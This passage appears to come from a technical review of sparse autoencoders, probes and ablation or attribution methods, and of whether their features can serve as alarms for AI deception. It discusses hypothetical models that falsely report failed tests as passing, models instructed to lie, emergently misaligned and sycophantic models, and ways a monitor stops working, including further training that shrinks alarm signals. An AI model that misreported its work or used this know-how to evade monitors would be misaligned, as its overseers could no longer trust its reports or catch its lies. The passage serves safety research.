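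Some tests, including one of Anthropic's, also give more weight to examples on which the latent is more active. A latent can therefore score highly even if it responds to one concept when strongly active but to several when weakly active. Another of Anthropic's tests, the "sort eval", uses the texts that most strongly activate a latent, rather than a written description, to predict which other texts will activate it.

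All of these methods start from examples on which the unit is active, and the choice of examples can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 looked like song titles in one collection of text but had nothing to do with song titles in another, drawn from Wikipedia. Many neurons had a consistent pattern within each collection, but the pattern differed between collections. This was partly because common collections of text cover only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the top examples can look alike because there are few alternatives. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets. For a monitor, one of these should be the traffic it will check.

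Giving a unit only one description can also hide its other meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) generates several descriptions for each unit, converts them to vectors and measures how similar they are. Less similar descriptions indicate a more polysemantic unit.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Coverage is how many of the concepts a model knows have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues measured it for London's boroughs and found latents for only about 60% of them. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

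The missing concepts were mostly rare. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working latents, a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having a latent. A kind of misconduct that training data seldom describe could easily be rarer than that.

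Information about a concept can be present even when no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A linear probe can use such a combination, unlike a monitor restricted to one latent.

### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

Researchers measure specificity on texts where the latent is active, which are easy to collect. To measure sensitivity, they need texts that have the property, whether or not the latent is active. If a language model writes these texts, it may leave out unusual forms of the property. The latent's description may also be broader than what the latent represents, which makes the latent look unreliable. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of sensitivity. They confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent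 was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of the languages they tried.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a harder test of the same four latents. For each description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and rated from 0 to 10 how relevant the description was to each. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test that latent. The other three latents were inactive in most snippets where their concept was clearly present, even though activity on a single token would have counted as a detection. For example, the brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage about axons failing to grow through scar tissue, the transit latent on a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions latent on a description of Angkor Wat.

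Templeton and colleagues had presented these latents as clear examples, and they were specific, but as alarms they would have missed most of what their names suggest. Choosing the most sensitive latent instead didn't solve the problem. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences appeared to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, many of which have nothing to do with the brain. For tourist attractions, Anthropic found a latent that responded to their history and was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10, but not in all lower-rated snippets. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary and suggested that a family of latents, each covering different circumstances, may together represent a broad topic.

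Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did not use descriptions. They collected 15 short texts on which a latent was active and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. They defined sensitivity as the share of new texts on which the latent was active. They applied this method to a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

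Most latents did well, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained the failures, human judges compared 62 texts on which latents had failed to activate with the original examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

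Tian and colleagues also found that latents in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. A safety team that wants latents for rare concepts needs a large dictionary, so it may have to accept more misses from each latent.

These averages look far better than Anthropic's results mainly because the two tests measured different things. Tian and colleagues tested whether a latent is active on texts like those that already activate it, while Anthropic tested whether it is active on texts that match its description. A latent for false claims about software tests could easily pass the first test and still miss every other kind of lie, so an operator who deploys it as a deception alarm needs the result of the second. Tian and colleagues also tested only latents that were active at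 least 15 times in two million tokens and remained active on shortened examples, which excluded nearly four fifths of the million-latent dictionary. A latent for a model secretly planning to deceive someone would probably have been active too rarely to be included.

### Feature splitting

One reason a latent covers less than its description is feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Each of these latents may be monosemantic, but an alarm built on one of the eleven would miss whatever the other ten represent.

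Splitting is manageable if the parts are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a linear probe on the most useful latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent clearly improved the probe, they counted it as another part of the same feature.

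A monitor can likewise raise an alarm when any one of several latents is active, but this produces more false alarms. If each of ten latents is wrongly active on 0.1% of harmless texts, and no two are wrongly active on the same text, the combined false positive rate is 1%.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious failure. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead. They call this feature absorption, because the narrower latent has absorbed a case that the general one would otherwise cover.

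This solution can have a lower sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The token "short" has both properties, so its activation vector is $s + t$. With one latent for each direction, the SAE uses both at strength 1, and the sum in the penalty is 2. If the second latent's direction is $s + t$ instead, that latent can reconstruct the vector alone. The vector's length is √2, so the sum is about 1.41. The first latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice. Since "short" always starts with S, including $s$ in the second latent's direction never causes an error.

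Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned a correct latent for each. They then made one rare property occur only with a common one. The latent for the common property still had exactly the right direction, but it was inactive whenever the rare property was present. The latent for the rare property had a direction that combined both.

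In Gemma, the "short" latent's direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on the token "short" as the main latent normally was on its own tokens, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took out the part of it along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

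Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, more often in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active per token. Their count was conservative because it included only cases where the general latent was completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect. Changing the sparsity didn't remove the problem. "First-letter" latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in the SAEs with the fewest active latents, and low specificity and high sensitivity in those with the most.

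First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. Absorption could also affect more important properties, and Chanin and colleagues warned about relying on latents to track deceptive behaviour. If a dictionary has a general latent for deception and a narrower one for false reports of test results, the narrower latent could absorb the general one, which would then be inactive during those false reports. Someone who reads the texts on which the general latent is active would see only genuine deception and conclude that it works. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiment, latents labelled "deception" were rarely active while the models lied. Absorption might be one reason, though poor labels would have the same effect.

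### Scores based on similarity

Several newer scores measure monosemanticity without a written description, mostly for models that process images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. A separate encoder model converts each image to a vector so that the images can be compared.

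Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that this score depends heavily on the encoder. Some encoders give similar vectors to all images. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 with the CLIP encoder and 0.07 with DINOv3. Scores were consistently highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, so a high score may reflect the encoder more than the latent.

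Their alternative uses only the SAE. For two images that both activate a latent, let A and B be the sets of all latents active on each. The similarity is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A latent's score is the average over many such pairs. A latent for birds' wings should score well because images with wings also tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers.

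Such scores could be misleading for safety features. A thriller, a report on a corporate takeover and a model's plan to deceive its operator have little in common besides betrayal, so a latent that picked out betrayal in all of them might score low. A latent that responded only to betrayal in thrillers would probably score higher, although it would miss betrayal elsewhere.

Scores can also conflict with human judgement. *CBM-Bench* (2026), which evaluates image classifiers that base their decisions on recognisable concepts, tested an existing score for polysemanticity. The score rated all the models as highly polysemantic, which contradicted studies in which people judged the concepts. The paper therefore proposes another score, intended to match human judgements better. It also warns that a concept can look consistent across images and still combine several meanings.

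### Whether better scores predict better use

Wang and colleagues asked whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three small language models. For each SAE, they compared its average interpretability score with a steering score that combined how well the output expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was.

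Interpretability and steering performance were only weakly related, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. In a randomly chosen pair of the SAEs, this means the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and close to zero or slightly negative among those with more than 500. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering with these latents worked much better, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

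An interpretability score therefore poorly predicts how much control a latent gives over the model. The latent could still work well in a monitor, which doesn't need to control anything. In a test somewhat closer to monitoring, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear probe to classify images from SAE latents, then removed the latents it relied on most for a given class. Accuracy tended to fall more for SAEs with higher monosemanticity scores. When the encoder was CLIP, their score predicted the drop better than the similarity score that depends on the encoder. A larger drop suggests that the information about a class is concentrated in a few latents, which would help a monitor that uses only a few.

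*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* trains SAEs with labelled examples so that chosen concepts get their own latents. In tests on toxic language, writing style and private attributes, the method improved both monosemanticity and detection. But the labels could have caused both improvements, so the result doesn't establish that the latents were better detectors because they were more monosemantic. A team with labels can also train a linear probe, and in Chanin and colleagues' test on first letters, no SAE's latents performed as well as the probes.

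## What it means for a model to use a feature

A feature can have a single meaning and still play no part in what the model does. Suppose a model runs some software tests, the tests fail, and the model writes "all tests passed". A researcher who has found a feature for failed tests could make four different claims:

- The failure is decodable. An outside classifier can tell from the activations that the tests failed.
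- The feature tracks the failure. It is active when tests fail and inactive when they pass.
- The feature is a potential cause of the false report. Some change to the feature would change what the model writes.
- The feature is an actual cause of the false report. The model wrote it partly because the feature was active.

The argument about alarms holds only if the behaviour depends on the feature when nobody is interfering with the model, which is the claim about actual causes. Most available evidence supports one of the other claims.

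### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science draw a similar distinction between brain states that represent something and those that merely vary with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three of their conditions for representation into tests for language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

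A probe that succeeds on unseen examples is enough to establish information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If tests fail half the time, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the failure.

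To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher reduces it and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if a sentence begins "The man with the children" and the model uses the information that "man" is singular, removing that information should make the model about equally likely to produce "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" could also make the output worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model used the noun's number. Nobody knows exactly how later layers extract the information, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. It must also leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, which experiments can only approximate.

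A test for misrepresentation checks whether correcting a representation improves the model's output. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the suspicion.

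Misrepresentation matters for a deception monitor because a model that writes "all tests passed" after misreading the log has made a false report without lying. Correlation alone can't reveal the misreading. *Use and usability*, a 2026 survey of the concept of representation, gives the example of a person wearing prisms who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so the correlation between them doesn't reveal the error.

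*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This is an advantage for monitoring, because a model may use the information that a test failed when it decides which bug to fix but not when it writes its report.

### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared how well probes could decode a property from BERT with how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions. BERT predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a linear probe on the last layer, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared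 with about 94% of the time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Always guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
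| Part of speech (broad) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property (a rank correlation of 0.085). Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode.

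The table gives much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech than that it uses grammatical relations. Removing the broad part-of-speech categories did far more damage than the random control. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

"Unused" also has a narrow meaning here. In the experiment in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, and removing information about phrase boundaries from some middle layers lowered it more. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes such information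 as "leftover". Elazar and colleagues' method also deletes only what a linear probe can read, so the model might still use the property in another form.

Probes can decode properties that a model didn't need for its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes performed about equally well whether or not the task required the property.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe closer to safety monitoring. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from one layer reversed the model's answer to 18% of the statements, so the direction affected the answers.

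They then compared the probe's direction with the latents of an SAE. Among the 100 latents most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists reversed 12% of the answers. Removing the 16 most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much but reversed only 6% of the answers. Removing 16 random latents reversed under 1%.

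Part of this gap arises because alignment doesn't reflect how active a latent is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose latents by how much they contributed to the probe's score on real examples, removing 16 of them reversed almost 18% of the answers. The probe therefore relied largely on information that affected the model's answers. But nearly all the reversals they examined in detail were from "true" to "false", whichever answer was correct, so this information doesn't control honesty specifically. The experiment covers only one layer of one model and lies the model was instructed to tell.

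### Potential and actual causes

Changing a feature and seeing the behaviour change seems to prove that the model uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small counterexample. Their network takes a number $x$, computes three internal values and combines them into an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

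The value $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The value $h_1$ copies the input exactly but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ is always zero, so it never affects the output, although the output would change if someone altered it. Makelov and colleagues call $h_2$ dormant.

Suppose a researcher tests the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. For an input of 1, the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). The researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the part of the activations along this direction with the corresponding part from the run on 5. The values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The direction combines a copy of the input that the output doesn't depend on with a value that is normally zero, but the researcher could wrongly conclude from this result that it is where the network stores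 the input.

Makelov and colleagues found what appears to be the same effect in GPT-2 small when it chose between "Mary" and "John". They searched one layer for a direction that would change the model's choice. Transferring activations along that direction from one sentence to another cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, but transferring the entire layer's activations didn't reduce it at all. The direction could therefore influence the answer even though the layer as a whole wasn't normally doing so. The layer might instead contain two real influences that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely.

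Checking for unnaturally large activations can miss such cases, because the intervention can activate a dormant pathway while changing the activations no more than switching between two ordinary inputs would (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

Ablation can also make a feature look unused when the model does use it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. If two features were both active and either would have led the model to write the false report, removing only one would not prevent the report. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. An ablation that has no effect therefore shows that the behaviour can occur without that feature, but the model may still use it.

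### A network with two variables

A still simpler network helps to separate what a monitor needs from what an explanation of the model needs. Imagine a model that reports on its own tasks and writes a false report exactly when a task has failed. Let $a$ be 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the task produced a long log. The network has two internal variables and one output:

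$$u = a, \qquad v = b, \qquad y = u$$

An output of 1 is a false report. A probe on $v$ can recover the length of the log perfectly, but setting $v$ to zero never changes a report because no connection leads from $v$ to the output.

Suppose a safety team doesn't know how the network works and tries $v$ as an alarm for false reports. In the team's test data, 100 of 1,000 tasks failed. Logs were long for 90 of the failures and for 9 of the 900 successes, so the alarm catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Then the company changes its logging software, and 10% of logs are long whatever the outcome. The alarm now flags 10% of false reports and 10% of honest ones, so it no longer helps distinguish them. Nothing inside the network has changed, and an alarm on $u$ would still be perfect.

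If the network is changed so that $v = a$, the unused variable $v$ always equals the used variable $u$. An alarm on $v$ then catches every false report and never flags an honest one, however the inputs change. Setting $v$ to zero still has no effect on the reports.

The alarm works in only one of the two networks, but the team can't tell which network it has by ablating $v$, because the result is the same in both.

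### Indicators and causes

The copied variable illustrates the main objection to requiring causal use, which is that a monitor needs only a reliable indicator. A thermometer indicates a room's temperature without heating the room, and smoke indicates a fire without causing it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses both examples in discussing how one thing can carry information about another. The objection defeats the strong reading of the argument with respect to causal use.

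Causal questions still matter. People trust a thermometer because they know that heat makes the liquid expand. The safety team has no such knowledge about $v$. The alarm did well in tests before the change in logging, but a copied variable would have done about as well. To justify trusting the alarm, the team must establish that a shared cause produces both the feature and the behaviour.

Success on unseen examples isn't sufficient evidence of this. Harding discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a system can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds for a single underlying reason and not by coincidence. Harding argues that a probe's success on unseen examples demonstrates such a reason. But the log-length alarm would also have passed on unseen examples collected before the logging changed. If failures tend to produce error messages that fill the log, its correlation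 wasn't a coincidence either, but the reason for it no longer applied after the change.

The team could learn more by making tasks fail without lengthening their logs, and by lengthening the logs of tasks that succeeded. A copied variable would change with failure, while a merely correlated one would change with log length. This causal experiment tests whether failure affects the feature, which is what matters for an indicator, whereas ablation tests whether the feature affects the report.

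Further training can make even a perfect copy unreliable. Write the copy as $v = wa$, with the weight $w$ starting at 1. Nothing connects $v$ to the output, so $w$ has no effect on the network's errors, and training on those errors can't correct $w$ if it drifts. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9999, it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss every false report, even though the reports hadn't changed. Training that penalised the model for setting off the alarm could reduce $w$ much faster, without preventing any false reports.

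Causal use offers some protection against changes during further training, because the variable $u$ can't disappear while the reports depend on it alone. But training could shrink $u$ to a tenth of its size and multiply its effect on the output by ten, so that $u$ no longer reaches a fixed alarm threshold. Training could also create another route to false reports that bypasses $u$. An alarm on a used variable therefore also needs retesting after further training, although it has one less way to fail than an alarm on an unused variable.

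A feature can be a good indicator but have little causal power. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe perfectly separated invented things from real ones. One SAE latent was active for 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often. Adding the direction between the two groups' average activations made the model invent more answers.

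The latent could still serve as an alarm for questions about invented things. It would be a worse alarm for made-up answers, because without intervention the model made up answers to only about 70% of those questions. Galeone and colleagues also found a single direction that both detected whether the model would wrap computer-readable output in formatting marks and removed those marks when they added it to the activations.

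Researchers measured the cosine similarity between a model's direction for detecting invented things and its direction for producing refusals. It was 0.12 both before and after the model was trained to follow instructions, which suggests that some of the geometry survives further training. But they calculated both directions from the model's output weights, so the result doesn't show that a detector fitted before that training would still work after it.

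### Matching latents that never become active

An SAE latent can also fail to track a property even when its direction almost exactly matches the property's. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this in a toy network that stored 22 properties in eight dimensions. Bal trained a good SAE, which kept four latents active at a time, and a deliberately degraded one, which kept 13. For each property, Bal found the latent with the best-matching direction and then presented the property alone 500 times. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active, so ablating them did nothing. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in the good SAE, though both matched their property's direction almost perfectly.

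The 17 cases are less surprising than they sound, because Bal normally counts a match only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, and identifies just one of the 17 as meeting that standard. In a later run, 3 of the 18 latents that met the standard in the degraded SAE were never active. For the good SAE, the count was again 2 of 22.

Some near-perfect matches were never active because the network had stored some properties as pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. The SAE learned one latent for each pair's axis. Since an SAE latent can't be negative, it was active for only one property of the pair. In the later run, latent 78 was active on every example of property 1 and on no example of property 8, whose direction was almost exactly opposite.

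Forcing the latent to a negative value nevertheless produced property 8 in the output. The effect on that property was 310 times the average effect on the others. Bal found five such cases across the two SAEs, with ratios from 143 to 310. Ablating these latents had no effect on those properties. The five cases involved only three different pairs of properties, because both SAEs had learned two of the same pairs. These latents are potential rather than actual causes, since they never take negative values without intervention.

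Bal describes such features as unmonitorable yet steerable. Strictly, they are unmonitorable only through the latent. A linear probe pointing the opposite way would detect property 8 whenever property 1 was absent. The toy network does use property 8 to produce its output, so the failure is in the SAE.

Bal also tested a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight example texts and eight counterexamples each. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Bal estimated them from average activations and lowered the standard for a match to 0.5. Seven latents met it, and one of them was never active on its concept. With so few cases, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. A single latent was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so either the latent or the matching method was unreliable.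 The toy results come from one small artificial network, and Bal trained each SAE only once in the later run. Bal doesn't expect the percentages to carry over to large models.

Bal advises validating monitoring and steering separately and repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE. Experiments on larger models support testing them separately. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B separately on how well they matched the words that activated them and how much they promoted matching words in the output. Few latents scored high on both. One that was strongly active on the word "primary" didn't steer the model towards writing about it. Another steered the model towards hair but scored zero for matching its input. Latents in early layers mostly reflected the input, while those in late layers mostly influenced the output.

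The ability to steer a model with a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature will work as a monitor. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares directions from several steering methods as monitors on 11 tasks. The directions learned by two fine-tuning methods did only slightly better than random ones.

Bal treats ablation as the test for monitoring, but ablating a latent can have no effect for two reasons. The latent may have been inactive, in which case the monitor would miss the property. Or it may have been active without the model using it, like the copied variable, in which case the monitor could still work. Bal's simpler check of the latent's sensitivity separates these cases, though a monitor also has to be tested for false alarms. Ablation also helps determine whether the behaviour could continue without the feature.

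## Testing causal use by ablation, attribution and steering

Suppose again that a model's software tests fail and it writes "all tests passed". A researcher has found an SAE latent that is active when tests fail, and wants to know whether it helped produce the false report. Reading the texts that activate the latent can't settle this because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent could respond consistently to something without having any function. The researcher has to find out how changing the latent affects the report.

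Four methods are in common use. Ablation removes the latent, attribution estimates the effect of removing it, steering sets it to a chosen strength, and patching replaces its value with the one from a run on another input.

### Ablation

The researcher first runs the model normally and records the loss L, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the false report. The researcher then repeats the run, changes the activation vector $x$ at one layer, and lets the later layers continue from the changed vector. Let $d$ be the latent's direction, with length 1, and $f$ its strength. Zero ablation subtracts the latent's whole contribution:

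$$x \leftarrow x - f\,d$$

Mean ablation moves the vector's extent along $d$ to its average instead, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts:

$$x \leftarrow x - \big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

In both cases the effect is the change in loss:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}$$

If the probability of the false report falls from 60% to 30%, ΔL is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive ΔL is evidence that the latent was an actual cause of the report on that input, while a negative ΔL means the latent was making the report less likely. Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE latent because the latent is inactive on most tokens. The activation along a probe's direction may be large on every input, so setting it to zero could put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

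Ablation needs a separate run for every latent. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes work at OpenAI that typically uses a dictionary of two million latents, far too many to ablate one by one.

### Attribution

Attribution replaces those extra runs with a calculation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, a vector that records how fast the loss changes as each entry of $x$ changes. Moving $x$ a small distance $s$ against the direction $d$ changes the loss by about $-s\,(g \cdot d)$. In mean ablation, that distance is $(x - \bar{x}) \cdot d$. The estimated effect is therefore

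$$\Delta L \approx \delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d\big)$$

A single backward pass through the model gives $g$, after which each latent needs only two dot products.

Suppose one latent has a gradient $g \cdot d$ of −0.5 and an activation 4 above its average. Its attribution is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. Another latent's activation is 10 above its average, but its gradient is only −0.01, so its attribution is 0.1. A researcher who looked only at activity would choose the second latent, even though its estimated effect is one twentieth as large.

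Looking only at the gradient causes the opposite mistake. A latent with a gradient of −2 whose activation is exactly average has an attribution of zero. It could have made the false report more likely, but it contributed nothing this time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise use the gradient to find latents that could cause a completion and attribution to find those that did. They therefore think it best to calculate attribution on text the model produced, since the aim is to explain the model's own behaviour.

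The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between the latent's current value and its average. Suppose the probability of a false report is $\sigma(z)$, where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps numbers to between 0 and 1, and the latent raises $z$ from 0 to 8. Removing the latent lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the slope at $z = 8$ is about 0.0003, so attribution predicts a fall of only 0.003. A latent that fully determined the behaviour could therefore receive a negligible score. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values, but it takes more computation.

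### Attribution in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues checked attribution against ablation on two prompts. They used zero as the baseline and measured the model's preference for one next word over another instead of the loss. In one prompt, John wanted to be alone, and the model had to complete how he felt. Of the two latents with the largest effect on its preference for "sad" over "happy", one represented a desire to be alone and the other represented sadness. Several of the most active latents responded only to the start of the text, and others to the word "alone" or to "be" in phrases like "want to be".

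For the other prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Its top answer was Sacramento, which is correct, and its most likely alternative was Albany. The five latents with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. Activity predicted ablation effects poorly. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active over the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

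Changing the prompt helped rule out the possibility that these latents mattered only because they were related to the subject. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects on the answer "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

Across the John prompt and the first Bryant prompt, attribution correlated with the ablation effect at 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activity. This strongly supports using attribution to shortlist latents, but it comes from only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mostly found latents for the output or for simple properties of the input. The results also depended on the alternative answer used for comparison.

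A team that looks for a deception latent by listing the most active latents during a lie could therefore miss the ones that the lie depends on. Those latents could still be good alarms despite their low rank, because an alarm compares a latent's activation with its own threshold, not with other latents. Attribution can also help find latents relevant to harmful content. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" in the model's refusal was a general harm latent, which also responds to credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

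### OpenAI's comparison of attribution and activity

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested on a larger scale whether attribution finds better latents than activity does. They began with a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned on other topics. They collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. Each pair had one misaligned and one aligned completion of the same prompt. They subtracted each latent's attribution for the aligned completion from its attribution for the misaligned one, and kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference.

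For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one, following OpenAI's earlier work on misalignment. They then suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and amplified it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. They also steered with random latents to estimate the range of effects expected by chance. They repeated the study with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs.

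In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution could push the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger. Attribution needs only the misaligned model, whereas the other method also requires a similar model without the problem. The steering result isn't surprising, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge, because attribution favours latents with a large gradient, and steering those should have the most effect. But it confirms that a large difference in activity is a weak sign of causal importance.

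In both studies, the latent with the highest attribution was also the strongest for steering an aligned model towards the bad behaviour. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text, but the ordinary texts that most activated it were long, emotional arguments about politics. An alarm built on it could therefore flag many people who were only arguing about politics.

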